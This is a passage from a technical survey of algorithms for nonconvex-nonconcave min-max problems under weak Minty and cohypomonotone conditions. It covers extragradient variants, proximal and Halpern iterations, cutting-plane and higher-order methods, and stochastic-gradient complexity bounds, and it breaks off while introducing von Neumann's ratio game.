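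The guaranteed decrease is largest at θ = 1 − ρ/η, where it equals (η − ρ)²‖g‖². After T relaxed steps, at least one of the points J(z) therefore satisfies ‖F(J(z))‖ ≤ D/((η − ρ)√T), where D is again the distance from the starting point to z*.

The linear test problem with L = 1 and ρ = 0.6 is

f(x, y) = −0.3x² + 0.8xy + 0.3y².

EG+ with γ = 1/L multiplies the squared distance to the origin by 1 + 0.64α + 3.2α², which is above 1 for every α. The proximal rows in the table use η = 0.9, which requires θ < 2/3.

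| Method | Factor for the squared distance per step | Distance after 100 steps, from 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EG+, α = 0.2 | 1.256 | 89,000 |
| EG+, α = 0.01 | 1.007 | 1.4 |
| Full proximal step | 1.370 | 6.8 million |
| Relaxed step, θ = 2/3 | 1 | 1 |
| Relaxed step, θ = 0.6 | 0.956 | 0.10 |
| Relaxed step, θ = 1/3 | 0.877 | 0.0014 |

EG+ would converge on this problem with a trial step γ above 15/7 and a small enough α. But a trial step longer than 1/L is not safe in general. On the convex-concave function (x² − y²)/2, for which L is also 1, it overshoots the solution, and the update then moves the players away from it.

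### Computing the resolvent

If η < 1/L, the proximal equation w = z − ηF(w) has exactly one solution, and repeated substitution converges to it even when F is not monotone. The relaxed step also requires η > ρ, so a suitable η exists exactly when ρ < 1/L.

Alacaoglu and colleagues turned this argument into an algorithm that also handles constraints. Its outer loop takes relaxed steps with θ = 1 − ρ/η, and its inner loop approximates J with Tseng's method. The inner problem is easy because z + ηF(z) is strongly monotone with constant 1 − ηL. The number of inner steps needs to grow only logarithmically with the outer step number. To reach ‖F‖ ≤ ε, the method needs on the order of 1/ε² gradient evaluations, up to a logarithmic factor.

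The cost rises steeply near the limit. Apart from logarithms and a factor of at most 2, their bound on the number of gradients is proportional to

D²/(ε²(η − ρ)²(1 − ηL)).

The best choice is η = (2 + ρL)/(3L), and the bound then grows like 1/(1 − ρL)³. Raising ρL from 0.6 to 0.96 multiplies the bound by about 1,000.

Relaxed steps go back to work by Mark Krasnosel'skii and Robert Mann in the 1950s. *Stable Nonconvex-Nonconcave Training via Linear Interpolation* (2023) had applied a similar method to cohypomonotone problems, but only for ρ below 1/(2L). Alacaoglu and colleagues explain that earlier analyses required J never to move two points farther apart, which holds only for ρ up to η/2. They instead used a weaker property from Bauschke and colleagues, that a suitable mixture of J and the identity map never moves two points farther apart. Their method needs an inner loop, and they name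 finding a single-loop method with the same range of ρ as an open problem.

### Several trial steps

Fan, Li and Chen (2024), in *Weaker MVI Condition*, had allowed ρ above 1/(2L) with a different method. It takes n successive GDA steps from z, with lengths γ₁, …, γₙ, to find a trial point z̄. It then returns to z and applies the projection rule for the update. The rule works as long as z̄ is more than ρ‖F(z̄)‖ ahead of z, measured along −F(z̄).

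Write δᵢ = γᵢL. During the i-th trial step, F can change by at most δᵢ times its current length. If the δᵢ add up to at most 1, the worst case is that all the gradients are parallel and each is 1 + δᵢ times as long as the one before. The early steps are then short compared with F(z̄) and contribute little. Adding up the steps gives a telescoping sum, and z̄ is ahead of z by at least

(1/L)(1 − 1/((1 + δ₁)(1 + δ₂)⋯(1 + δₙ)))‖F(z̄)‖.

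The factor in front of ‖F(z̄)‖ is the limit on ρ. This limit is 1/(2L) for one step of 1/L and 5/(9L) for two steps of 1/(2L). With many tiny steps, the trial path follows the continuous motion for a time 1/L, and the limit tends to (1 − 1/e)/L ≈ 0.63/L. Letting the steps add up to more than 1/L gives larger limits, but these are harder to compute. Fan and colleagues proved the best value for two steps and found the best values for three and four steps numerically.

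| Trial steps n | Limit on ρL, equal steps of 1/(nL) | Limit on ρL, best steps found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.556 | 0.583 |
| 3 | 0.578 | 0.632 |
| 4 | 0.590 | 0.658 |

They also proposed an adaptive version that keeps taking GDA steps until the length of the resulting update stops growing. On the linear test problem, if the trial steps are infinitely short, this version reaches the solution in one iteration for every ρ below 1/L. The trial path spirals around the solution until −F(z̄) is parallel to the line from z to the solution, and the projection then lands exactly on the solution. On a PolarGame with ρL ≈ 0.89, the method left the attracting cycle in its first iteration, which took 30 trial steps.

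The "forsaken" example of Hsieh and colleagues is far outside this theory. Fan and colleagues calculated that it needs ρ ≈ 1.52 on the square [−3/2, 3/2]², which makes ρL about 19. The adaptive method stalled on this example at first, but it reached the solution after they added a rule to continue from the end of the trial path whenever the update becomes very short.

Successive GDA steps follow the continuous motion, whereas repeated substitution restarts from z in each round and so approaches the proximal point. Fan and colleagues suggested looking for trial steps that better approximate the proximal point, and Alacaoglu and colleagues compute such steps with an inner loop.

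### The limits so far

The next table lists the proven limits, with ρ defined as before, and adds two works. *Accelerated Single-Call Methods for Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (2022) handles constraints with one new gradient per step, but over a much smaller range of ρ. A 2023 method by Xufeng Cai, Alacaoglu and Diakonikolas has a range that goes past 1/(2L) for unconstrained cohypomonotone problems.

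| Work | Condition | ρL below | Gradients for ‖F‖ ≤ ε, up to constants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diakonikolas and colleagues | weak Minty | 1/8 | 1/ε² |
| *Accelerated Single-Call Methods* | weak Minty | 0.05 | 1/ε² |
| Pethick and colleagues; Böhm | weak Minty | 1/2 | 1/ε² |
| Fan and colleagues | weak Minty | 0.63 | 1/ε² |
| Alacaoglu and colleagues | weak Minty | 1 | 1/ε², times a logarithm |
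| *Accelerated Single-Call Methods* | cohypomonotone | 1/60 | 1/ε |
| Lee and Kim; Cai and colleagues | cohypomonotone | 1/2 | 1/ε |
| Xufeng Cai and colleagues | cohypomonotone | 0.71 | 1/ε, times a logarithm |
| Alacaoglu and colleagues | cohypomonotone | 1 | 1/ε, times a logarithm |

For operators without a global Lipschitz constant, the limit can depend on the starting point. Under roughly the same assumption as Choudhury and Loizou, with constants L₀ and L₁, *Next-Generation Iterative Algorithms for Large-Scale Min-Max Optimization* (2025) proves convergence if

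4ρ < ν/(L₀(1 + L₁D·e^(L₁D))),

where the constant ν sets the length of the trial step. The tolerable ρ thus shrinks exponentially with the starting distance D.

### Is 1/L a real barrier?

Fan and colleagues conjectured that first-order methods cannot handle ρ beyond 1/L. They point out that once ρ reaches 1/L, both F(z) = Lz and F(z) = −Lz satisfy the weak Minty condition, so −F may point straight at the solution or straight away from it. The earlier lower bound of −ρL on the cosine of the angle between −F(z) and the direction to z* is then −1, which every cosine satisfies. The resolvent also breaks down, because for F(z) = −Lz and η = 1/L the equation w = z − ηF(w) becomes w = z + w, which has no solution unless z = 0.

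None of this proves the conjecture, since a method could notice the sign of F and adapt. There seems to be no published proof or refutation for first-order methods in general. But a standard example from numerical linear algebra settles the question for most of the methods described so far. Let z have N coordinates, and let F shift them by one place and multiply them by L:

F(z) = L·(z_N, z₁, z₂, …, z_{N−1}).

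Since ‖F(z)‖ = L‖z‖, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives ⟨F(z), z⟩ ≥ −‖F(z)‖‖z‖ = −‖F(z)‖²/L. The weak Minty condition therefore holds with ρ = 1/L. Because F is linear, cohypomonotonicity holds with the same constant. In suitably rotated coordinates, F is the operator of a quadratic min-max problem.

Suppose a method starts at (1, 0, …, 0) and can only add multiples of the gradients it has computed. The first gradient is a multiple of (0, 1, 0, …, 0), the next can have a nonzero third coordinate, and so on. For the first N − 1 gradients, the first coordinate of every point remains 1, and ‖F‖ never falls below its starting value. Therefore no such method, including GDA, EG+, anchored methods and relaxed proximal steps with an inner loop, can have a guarantee at ρ = 1/L that is independent of the dimension.

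The example does not cover methods that treat x and y differently, so the conjecture is still open for them. In the min-max version, the gradient of f multiplies every distance by exactly L, so one gradient descent step of size 1/L² on ½‖∇f‖² reaches the solution. A method can approximate that step with two gradients of f, but the two players then need steps of opposite sign.

### Why pairs of points allow a faster rate

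Under the weak Minty condition, the guarantee is that ‖F‖ at the best iterate falls like 1/√T. Cohypomonotonicity, which must hold for every pair of points, is enough for a rate of 1/T at the last iterate.

Let R(z) = F(J(z)). Applying the cohypomonotone inequality to J(z) and J(w), and using z = J(z) + ηR(z), gives

⟨R(z) − R(w), z − w⟩ ≥ (η − ρ)‖R(z) − R(w)‖².

Now take the relaxed step with the largest θ, which is T(z) = z − 2(η − ρ)R(z). Expanding ‖T(z) − T(w)‖² and inserting this inequality shows that

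‖T(z) − T(w)‖ ≤ ‖z − w‖ for all z and w.

A map with this property is called nonexpansive, and the same calculation works for every smaller θ. If we apply such a map repeatedly, the distance between consecutive iterates never grows. That distance is proportional to ‖R‖, so ‖R‖ never grows either, and the 1/√T bound for the best iterate also holds for the last one.

Halpern's iteration, the origin of the anchored methods, is faster. It mixes each step with the starting point:

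zₖ = (1/(k + 1))z₀ + (k/(k + 1))T(zₖ₋₁).

The proof works like Yoon and Ryu's for extra anchored gradient, but it is shorter. Let Gₖ = zₖ − T(zₖ), which is 2(η − ρ)R(zₖ). For a nonexpansive T,

⟨Gₖ − Gₖ₋₁, zₖ − zₖ₋₁⟩ ≥ ½‖Gₖ − Gₖ₋₁‖².

We can write the update in two ways:

k(zₖ − zₖ₋₁) = z₀ − zₖ − kGₖ₋₁,
(k + 1)(zₖ − zₖ₋₁) = z₀ − zₖ₋₁ − kGₖ₋₁.

Multiply the inequality by k(k + 1), and insert the first form next to Gₖ and the second next to Gₖ₋₁. The products ⟨Gₖ, Gₖ₋₁⟩ cancel, and what remains says that

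Vₖ = ½k(k + 1)‖Gₖ‖² + (k + 1)⟨Gₖ, zₖ − z₀⟩

never increases. Since V₀ = 0, we get

½k‖Gₖ‖² ≤ ⟨Gₖ, z₀ − z*⟩ − ⟨Gₖ, zₖ − z*⟩ ≤ D‖Gₖ‖ − ½‖Gₖ‖²,

and so ‖Gₖ‖ ≤ 2D/(k + 1). In terms of F,

‖F(J(zₖ))‖ ≤ D/((η − ρ)(k + 1)).

With ρ = 0.6, η = 0.9 and D = 1, the guarantee after 1,000 steps is 0.0033, compared with 0.105 for plain relaxed steps.

The bound 2D/(k + 1) is the best possible for general nonexpansive maps. *Higher-Order Derivatives Do Not Accelerate the Computation of Fixed Points* (2026) shows that methods cannot improve it even if they also use derivatives of T up to any fixed order.

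Alacaoglu and colleagues combine Halpern's iteration with an approximate J. They use half the largest θ, which makes the method less sensitive to errors. The error in J then only has to shrink slightly faster than k^(−3/2), whereas earlier analyses required k^(−3). Their guarantee is 4D/((η − ρ)(k + 1)) for every ρ below 1/L.

Methods without an inner loop currently cover a smaller range of ρ. Lee and Kim obtained the 1/k rate for ρ below 1/(2L) by adding an anchor to extragradient with two different step lengths, and Cai and colleagues obtained it for constrained problems. One variant in *Extragradient-Type Methods with O(1/k) Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Co-Hypomonotone Inclusions* (2023) requires ρL below 1/(2√34) ≈ 0.086, and a method in *Accelerated Extragradient-Type Methods* (2025) requires a step size of at least 8ρ.

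Without an anchor, the ranges of ρ for the last iterate are also small. Fan and colleagues cite 2023 results by Eduard Gorbunov and others, and by Quoc Tran-Dinh, that require ρL below 1/8. For a version that reuses the previous gradient, *Revisiting Extragradient-Type Methods* (2024) requires ρL to be at most 1/(16(1 + √2)) ≈ 0.026.

Nobody seems to have proved that the slower 1/√k rate is the best possible under the weak Minty condition alone. Halpern's proof needs the inequality between consecutive iterates, which weak Minty doesn't provide, but another proof might not need it. The lower bound of order 1/k for convex-concave problems also applies here, so the best possible rate lies between 1/k and 1/√k. *Perseus* (2022), a paper on higher-order methods, lists lower bounds under the plain Minty condition as future work.

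### Cutting instead of stepping

To bring ‖F‖ down to 10⁻⁶ under the weak Minty condition, the methods above may need on the order of 10¹² gradients. On bounded sets of low dimension, the algorithm of Anagnostides and colleagues needs far less computation, because its running time grows only with log(1/ε) and a power of the dimension d. It uses the ellipsoid method, which keeps an ellipsoid that contains the target. If the centre of the ellipsoid fails a test, the method cuts the ellipsoid in half and encloses the remaining half in a new ellipsoid, whose volume is smaller by a factor of at least e^(1/(2(d+1))).

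The set of Stampacchia solutions may not be convex, so a cut could remove part of it. The set of Minty solutions is convex because it is defined by one linear inequality, ⟨F(z), z − z*⟩ ≥ 0, for each point z. But it is hard to check whether a point is a Minty solution. Anagnostides and colleagues therefore keep the Minty solutions inside the ellipsoid but test only whether the centre is an approximate Stampacchia solution, which takes a single linear optimisation. If the centre a fails the test, the Minty inequality at a gives a cut that keeps every Minty solution.

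This plain version can fail because there may be only one Minty solution. A single point has no volume, so the ellipsoid can shrink without limit while its centre never passes the test. In the game xy, for example, F(a) is perpendicular to the line from a to the origin, so every cut passes through the solution.

An extragradient-like step fixes the problem. From the centre a, the algorithm takes a trial step to ã = a − ηF(a) and cuts through a at right angles to F(ã) instead of F(a). Without constraints and with η up to 1/L, the inequality 2⟨F(ã), F(a)⟩ ≥ ‖F(ã)‖² from the EG+ proof gives

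⟨F(ã), a − z*⟩ = ⟨F(ã), ã − z*⟩ + η⟨F(ã), F(a)⟩ ≥ (η/2)‖F(ã)‖².

Every Minty solution is then at least (η/2)‖F(ã)‖ away from the cut. With constraints, Anagnostides and colleagues prove a margin proportional to ε², with a factor that depends polynomially on L, on the radius R of the permitted set and on the largest value of ‖F‖. As long as no centre passes the test, no cut removes any of a small ball around the Minty solution. The remaining region's volume therefore cannot fall below that of the ball, so the algorithm must stop after a number of cuts polynomial in d and log(1/ε).

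If there is no Minty solution, the algorithm either finds an approximate Stampacchia solution or produces a proof that the Minty condition fails. The proof is a list of weighted points z for which the weighted average of ⟨F(z), w − z⟩ is positive for every permitted w, whereas a Minty solution w would make every term zero or negative.

### The ellipsoid method and the weak condition

Anagnostides and colleagues also prove a guarantee of this kind under a weak version of the Minty condition, but they measure the allowance differently. Their condition is

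⟨F(z), z − z*⟩ ≥ −κ·gap(z)², where gap(z) = max over permitted w of ⟨F(z), z − w⟩.

The condition in *Resolvent Ellipsoid for Minty Set Inclusions* (Soleymani, Farina and Jaillet, 2026) uses the gap, the amount by which z fails the Stampacchia inequality. The gap is at most 2R‖F(z)‖, so the condition implies the usual weak Minty inequality with ρ = 4κR². If ‖F‖ is at most of order RL, the largest κ the paper's theorem allows is of order 1/(LR²), which corresponds to ρ of order 1/L.

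Soleymani and colleagues replace the trial step by a proximal step. The cut goes through a at right angles to g = (a − J(a))/η, and every Minty solution is at least η‖g‖ away from it, which is exactly the distance that the proximal step moved. The argument needs no Lipschitz constant, so it also covers operators that have several values at a point, such as the slopes of a function at a kink. For the weak condition, the margin shrinks to (η − 4κR²)‖g‖, and the method needs on the order of

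d² log(R²/((η − 4κR²)ε))

proximal steps. With ρ = 4κR², the requirement is again that η be above ρ, as for the relaxed step.

For d = 10, R = 1, η = 0.5, κ = 0 and ε = 10⁻⁶, the volume argument gives an upper bound of about 3,300 proximal steps. This bound grows like d², and the method has to store a matrix with d² entries, which would be 10¹⁸ numbers for a neural network with a billion parameters. A newer cutting-plane method reduces the number of proximal steps to order d log(1/ε), but that is still too many for a network of this size.

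### Higher-order methods

Using derivatives of F can also reduce the number of steps. A method of order s uses F and its first s − 1 derivatives, so the gradient methods above have order 1. From z, an order-s method builds a Taylor polynomial of F and takes an implicit step on this polynomial to find the trial point z̄. It then updates from z along −F(z̄).

A rough calculation gives the rate. Let d now be the length of the trial step, and suppose the error of the Taylor polynomial is at most of order L_s·dˢ for some constant L_s. This error stays harmless if the step size is about 1/(L_s·dˢ⁻¹), which for s > 1 grows as d shrinks. Then ‖F(z̄)‖ is of order L_s·dˢ, and each update lowers the squared distance to z* by an amount of order d². After T steps, at least one step has had d at most of order D/√T, and at that step ‖F(z̄)‖ is at most of order L_s·Dˢ/T^(s/2). Reaching ‖F‖ ≤ ε therefore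 takes about 1/ε^(2/s) steps, or 1/ε² for s = 1 and 1/ε for s = 2.

*Perseus* proves a rate of 1/ε^(2/s) under the Minty condition, and *Beyond first-order methods for non-convex non-concave min-max optimization* (2023) gives a matching bound for the best iterate, with ‖F‖² of order 1/Tˢ. Vyas and Bullins (2026), in *Beyond First-Order Methods for ℓp-Structured Non-Monotone Variational Inequalities*, proved the rate under a weak condition adapted to the order of the method:

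⟨F(z), z − z*⟩ ≥ −(ρ/2)‖F(z)‖^((s+1)/s).

With this exponent, the allowance times the step size is proportional to d², the same order as the progress per step. For s = 1 this is the usual condition with half the ρ. For larger s, the condition allows more near a solution, where ‖F‖ is small, and less where ‖F‖ is large. The limit on ρ then depends on L_s, so it can't be compared with 1/L.

Vyas and Bullins also extend the result to ℓp norms. Their higher-order method allows a positive ρ for p between 2 and s + 1 and takes about 1/ε^(p/s) steps, whereas the ℓp version of EG+ by Diakonikolas and colleagues works only for ρ = 0.

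With the rates proved so far, higher-order methods do not close the gap to monotone problems. *Matching Higher-Order Oracle Complexity for Smooth Monotone Variational Inequalities* (2026) cites an upper bound of about 1/ε^(4/(3s+1)) steps for monotone F, which is 1/ε^(4/7) for s = 2, compared with 1/ε for s = 1. Each step also takes more computation. For s = 2, it involves the Jacobian of F and solving linear systems, which is rarely practical for large neural networks.

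## Noisy gradients

The methods so far use exact values of F. When people train neural networks, they estimate F from a random batch of examples, so each gradient contains an error. The usual model is

g(z) = F(z) + ζ,

where the error ζ averages zero and its squared length averages at most σ². Below, E stands for an average over the noise.

The standard way to handle noisy gradients is to shrink the steps over time so that the errors average out. But under the weak Minty condition, the trial step γ must stay longer than about 2ρ. If both steps of extragradient shrink, the method can end up on an attracting cycle. An alternative is to keep γ fixed and shrink only the update step αγ by reducing α. This removes the effect of noise in the update's gradient, but not of noise in the trial step.

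### Where the noise enters

Suppose first that the trial step uses the exact gradient and only the update is noisy. The EG+ inequality then gains one term:

E‖z⁺ − z*‖² ≤ ‖z − z*‖² − cαγ²‖F(z̄)‖² + α²γ²σ², with c = 1 − 2ρ/γ − α.

The progress is proportional to α and the noise to α², so the progress outweighs the noise when α is small. Summing over T steps with a constant α bounds the average of ‖F(z̄)‖² by D²/(cαγ²T) + ασ²/c. With α = D/(γσ√T), this equals 2Dσ/(cγ√T), so reaching ‖F‖ ≤ ε takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ steps instead of 1/ε². For ρ = 0, γ = 1/L and L = D = σ = 1, the bound reaches ε = 0.01 after about 400 million steps, compared with 40,000 without noise.

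Now let the trial step be noisy too, so that z̄ = z − γ(F(z) + ζ). The product that drives the EG+ proof becomes

⟨F(z̄), z − z*⟩ = ⟨F(z̄), z̄ − z*⟩ + γ⟨F(z̄), F(z)⟩ + γ⟨F(z̄), ζ⟩.

The last term need not average to zero, because z̄ depends on ζ. The error shifts z̄ by −γζ, which changes F(z̄) by at most L times the length of that shift, so the average of ⟨F(z̄), ζ⟩ can be as low as −γLσ². Multiplied by 2αγ², this gives a loss of up to 2αγ³Lσ² per step. The progress per step is also proportional to α, so a smaller α does not help, and the proof stalls once ‖F‖² falls to about 2γLσ²/c.

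For monotone problems, γ can shrink too, as long as it shrinks more slowly than the update. For weak Minty problems it cannot, because c falls to zero as γ approaches 2ρ. The best choice for small α is therefore γ = 4ρ, and even then the argument cannot give a bound on ‖F‖² smaller than 16ρLσ².

If F is linear and there are no constraints, the problem disappears because the noise adds γ²E⟨Jζ, ζ⟩ to the first product, where J is the Jacobian of F, and subtracts the same amount through the last. Pethick and colleagues proved that EG+ with a fixed trial step and a shrinking update converges in this case. For nonlinear F, the weak Minty condition gives only a lower bound on the first product, so the two effects are not guaranteed to cancel.

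The failure occurs even with a single player. Let the player minimise x²/2 for x ≥ 0 and x²/20 for x < 0, which is a convex function with L = 1, and let the gradient error be +σ or −σ with equal probability. At the solution x = 0, the trial point lands at γσ or −γσ. The gradients there are γσ and −γσ/10, which average to 0.45γσ instead of zero, so the update moves x away from the solution on average. With γ = 0.5 and σ = 0.1, the average gradient at the trial point is zero when x ≈ −0.043, and the method settles there as α shrinks. Halving γ roughly halves the distance from the solution.

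Constraints have a similar effect, even for linear F. Pethick and colleagues tested (x − 0.9)(y − 0.9) with x and y between −1 and 1. Near the solution, the projection moves trial points beyond 1 back to the boundary but leaves those on the other side unchanged, so the average trial point is biased. Two projected versions of the method reached only a neighbourhood of the solution, which shrank as γ decreased. On a shifted version of the linear test problem with ρL = 0.1, reducing γ did not shrink the neighbourhood.

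### Larger batches

The most direct remedy is to average m independent gradients at each point, which divides σ² by m. Diakonikolas and colleagues did this for EG+, assuming only that the errors have zero mean and bounded variance. The stalling level above then becomes γLσ²/m, and bringing it down to ε² requires m of order 1/ε². EG+ also needs on the order of 1/ε² steps, so it uses about 1/ε⁴ gradients in total.

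Their limit on ρ is given by Alacaoglu and colleagues as 1/(4√2·L), apparently in the original paper's convention. After conversion, the limit is ρL < 0.088, compared with ρL < 1/8 without noise.

Choudhury, Gorbunov and Loizou (2023) combined larger batches with the optimistic gradient method in *Single-Call Stochastic Extragradient Methods for Structured Non-monotone Variational Inequalities*. Their method has a long trial step and a short update, and computes one new batch gradient per step. A run of T steps uses batches of order T, and the smallest ‖F‖² falls like 1/T, which again gives a total of about 1/ε⁴ gradients. The method works for ρL up to 1/2. It also needs a weaker noise assumption, called expected residual, which allows the variance to grow with the squared distance from the solution. Böhm's noisy version of OGDA+ covers the same range of ρ, but Alacaoglu and colleagues calculate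 that it needs about 1/ε⁶ gradients.

Pethick and colleagues consider growing batches to require too much computation for most machine learning, but their method has the same 1/ε⁴ rate in total gradients. The methods differ in practice in how many examples they need per step. With σ = 1 and ε = 0.01, a batch method needs on the order of 10,000, whereas theirs can use one.

### Correcting the trial step

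The method of Pethick and colleagues, called bias-corrected stochastic extragradient or BC-SEG+, keeps a running estimate d of F at the current point:

dₖ = g(zₖ) + (1 − αₖ)(dₖ₋₁ − g(zₖ₋₁)),
z̄ₖ = zₖ − γdₖ,
zₖ₊₁ = zₖ − αₖγg(z̄ₖ).

The two gradients in the first line must come from the same random batch, while the last line uses a new one. Each step therefore requires three gradient evaluations instead of two.

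To see why this works, let eₖ = dₖ − F(zₖ) be the error of the estimate, and let ζₖ and ζₖ′ be the errors of the same batch at zₖ and at zₖ₋₁. The first line then becomes

eₖ = (1 − αₖ)eₖ₋₁ + αₖζₖ + (1 − αₖ)(ζₖ − ζₖ′).

Only a fraction αₖ of the new error enters directly. The last term is small because the players move only a distance of order αₖ₋₁ between the two points, and the same batch gives nearly the same error at nearby points. Each step therefore adds noise of order α² to ‖eₖ‖². Since the old error fades at rate α, ‖eₖ‖² settles at order α, so the noise in the trial step vanishes as the update shrinks, even though the trial step stays long.

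This argument needs an assumption that bounded variance does not provide. The gradients must be Lipschitz on average over the random batches,

E‖g(z) − g(w)‖² ≤ L̂²‖z − w‖²,

where g uses the same batch at z and w. Evaluating one batch at two points is easy in machine learning, but L̂ can be much larger than L. Pethick and colleagues give the example of N training examples of which one has Lipschitz constant NL and the others L. The average then has a constant of at most 2L, while L̂ is at least √N·L.

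The trial step may still be as long as 1/L, so the method works for every ρ below 1/(2L), as EG+ does without noise. A large L̂ requires a shorter update. For γ = 1/(2L), ρ = 0 and L̂ = 100L, their condition requires α to start below about 1/12,000.

With αₖ proportional to 1/√k, the expected ‖F‖² at a randomly chosen iterate falls like 1/√T, up to a logarithmic factor, so bringing ‖F‖ down to about ε again takes about 1/ε⁴ gradient evaluations. With αₖ proportional to 1/k, the last iterate converges to a stationary point with probability 1, but the guaranteed rate is much worse because the sum of the αₖ, which measures total progress, grows only like log T. A projected version of the method handles constraints for the same range of ρ.

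### Experiments with noise

Pethick and colleagues compared three methods on two problems, adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1 to every coordinate of F. Standard stochastic extragradient shrinks both the trial step and the update step like 1/k. Stochastic EG+ keeps both fixed, and BC-SEG+ keeps the trial step fixed but shrinks the update step like 1/k.

| Problem | Both steps shrink | Both steps fixed | BC-SEG+ |
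| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear test problem, ρL = 0.1 | diverged | reached a neighbourhood | converged |
| GlobalForsaken, ρL ≈ 0.36 | cycled | reached a neighbourhood | converged |

Standard extragradient failed on the first problem because its trial step started at 1/(36L) and shrank from there, far below the 2ρ = 0.2/L that the theory requires.

On GlobalForsaken, the fixed trial step escaped the attracting cycle even though the theory does not seem to cover the run, because the default trial step in these experiments, 1/(2L), is about 0.17 here, while 2ρ is about 0.24. Both test problems have two variables and artificial noise with the same variance everywhere. For such noise ζₖ and ζₖ′ are identical, so the last term of the error recursion vanishes, the most favourable case for BC-SEG+. The experiments are therefore a weak test of how well the method would work with the noise of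 real training batches, where the error depends on the point.

When the update shrank like 1/√k instead, the runs fluctuated much more. The guarantee for this schedule covers only an average over iterates, not the last iterate.

### Removing the bias of a proximal step

Alacaoglu and colleagues avoid the extra smoothness assumption and allow ρ up to 1/L. They again take relaxed proximal steps, but the inner loop that approximates the proximal point J(z) uses noisy gradients. The fraction θ shrinks roughly like 1/√k.

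The error in the approximate J(z) has a random part and a systematic part, its bias. The random part enters the distance inequality with a factor θ², so it averages out over the outer steps. The bias enters with a factor θ and does not average out, so it has to shrink as the run goes on. After n inner steps, the mean squared error is at most C/n for some constant C, so the bias is at most √(C/n). Making n large enough at every outer step would take about 1/ε⁶ inner steps in total.

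A technique called multilevel Monte Carlo gives the small bias of a long inner run at the average cost of a short one. Let yᵢ be the result of an inner run with 2ⁱ steps. The algorithm draws a random level I, equal to i with probability 2⁻ⁱ, and returns

y₀ + 2ᴵ(y_I − y_{I−1}),

or just y₀ if 2ᴵ exceeds a cap N. Level i occurs with probability 2⁻ⁱ and its difference has weight 2ⁱ, so the two factors cancel in the average. The sum telescopes to

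E[y₀ + (y₁ − y₀) + (y₂ − y₁) + …] = E[y_m], where 2ᵐ is the largest power of two up to N.

The estimate therefore has the same bias as a run with 2ᵐ steps. Long runs are rare, so for N = 1,024, one estimate takes 16 inner steps on average instead of 1,024.

The drawback is a larger variance. Level i contributes about C, the product of the squared weight 4ⁱ, the probability 2⁻ⁱ and a squared difference of order C/2ⁱ, so the variance grows like C log N. Alacaoglu and colleagues reduce it by averaging independent estimates, whose number grows only logarithmically. Their method needs about 1/ε⁴ gradients in expectation, up to logarithmic factors, for every ρ below 1/L. It handles constraints, and the gradient errors need only have zero mean and bounded variance.

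The published constants are far from practical. With a proximal step size of η = 1/(2L), the formulas give about 5 million independent estimates in the first outer step alone. Alacaoglu and colleagues say that they did not optimise these values, which they chose so that the algorithm does not need σ or the distance D as inputs.

The next table summarises the guarantees under the weak Minty condition. The costs omit constants and logarithms.

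| Method | Assumption on the noise | Constraints | ρL below | Gradients for ‖F‖ ≤ ε |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diakonikolas and colleagues, growing batches | bounded variance | no | 0.088 | 1/ε⁴ |
| Böhm, growing batches | bounded variance | no | 1/2 | 1/ε⁶ |
| Choudhury, Gorbunov and Loizou, growing batches | expected residual | no | 1/2 | 1/ε⁴ |
| Pethick and colleagues, bias correction | bounded variance, Lipschitz on average | yes | 1/2 | 1/ε⁴ |
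| Alacaoglu and colleagues, multilevel Monte Carlo | bounded variance | yes | 1 | 1/ε⁴ |

### The gap to monotone problems

In general, no method can find a point with ‖F(z)‖ ≤ ε using fewer than about σ²/ε² noisy gradients. For example, let F(z) = L(z − c), a monotone operator, where the point c is unknown. Each noisy gradient gives one measurement of Lc with variance σ², and finding a z with ‖F(z)‖ ≤ ε means knowing Lc to within ε. Averaging n measurements leaves an error of about σ/√n, so this takes on the order of σ²/ε² measurements.

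Algorithms reach this rate, up to logarithmic factors, for monotone problems without constraints. A method by Lesi Chen and Luo Luo (2022) also does so for cohypomonotone problems with ρ below 1/(2L). Alacaoglu and colleagues note as drawbacks that it has six nested loops and needs estimates of σ² and of the distance to the solution.

A simpler method by Alacaoglu and colleagues handles constrained cohypomonotone problems for every ρ below 1/L. It runs Halpern's iteration with a noisy inner loop and takes about 1/ε⁴ gradients to bring the last iterate to accuracy ε. As in the noiseless version, the inner loop's error at outer step k has to be of order k^(−3/2). This takes about k³ inner steps, because the squared error falls like one over the number of steps. Over about 1/ε outer steps, the inner steps add up to about 1/ε⁴. Under the older requirement of an error of order k⁻³, the total would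 be about 1/ε⁷.

Monotone problems have another advantage when F is an average over n training examples, because variance reduction can then lower the number of gradients needed. *Variance Reduced Halpern Iteration for Finite-Sum Monotone Inclusions* (Cai, Alacaoglu and Diakonikolas, 2023) uses this technique, which occasionally computes F on all n examples and in between corrects the stored value with small batches, evaluating each batch at both the old and the new point. The method needs about n + √n·L̂D/ε gradients of single examples, compared with nLD/ε for exact methods, where L̂ is again the average Lipschitz constant. For a million examples, L̂ = L and LD/ε = 1,000, this is about 2 million gradients instead of a billion, up to logarithms and constants. Cai and colleagues also argue that, for monotone Lipschitz operators, no method can improve on this count by more than logarithmic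 factors.

Pethick and colleagues explain that variance reduction does not transfer easily to weak Minty problems. Variance-reduced methods usually take steps of order 1/L̂, which can be √n times shorter than 1/L. Since the trial step has to exceed 2ρ, the largest tolerable ρ could shrink by the same factor, which is 1,000 for a million examples. BC-SEG+ uses similar corrections but keeps its trial step at the scale of 1/L.

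Under the weak Minty condition alone, the best known methods thus need on the order of 1/ε⁴ stochastic gradients, while the example above needs only 1/ε². At ε = 0.01, that is 100 million against 10,000, up to constants. Nobody seems to have proved that 1/ε⁴ is necessary. For minimising general nonconvex functions, 1/ε⁴ is optimal under bounded variance, and assuming that the stochastic gradients are Lipschitz on average lowers it to 1/ε³. These bounds do not automatically apply to weak Minty problems. BC-SEG+ also assumes gradients that are Lipschitz on average, but its guarantee is only 1/ε⁴, so a faster method may exist.

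## Whether real problems satisfy the condition, and what the solution is worth

All the guarantees for EG+ and its relatives assume that some point z* satisfies the weak Minty condition. Researchers have proved that such a point exists for a few kinds of problem, but not for GANs or adversarial training, the applications that motivated much of the research. Alacaoglu and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation.

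### Von Neumann's ratio game

The main example from an application is a small reinforcement learning game that von Neumann described in 1945. Two players repeat a round until the game stops. If they pick actions a and b, the second player wins R_ab from the first, and the game stops with probability S_ab. When the players randomise with probabilities x and y, the second player's expected total winnings are the average winnings per round divided by the average stopping probability:

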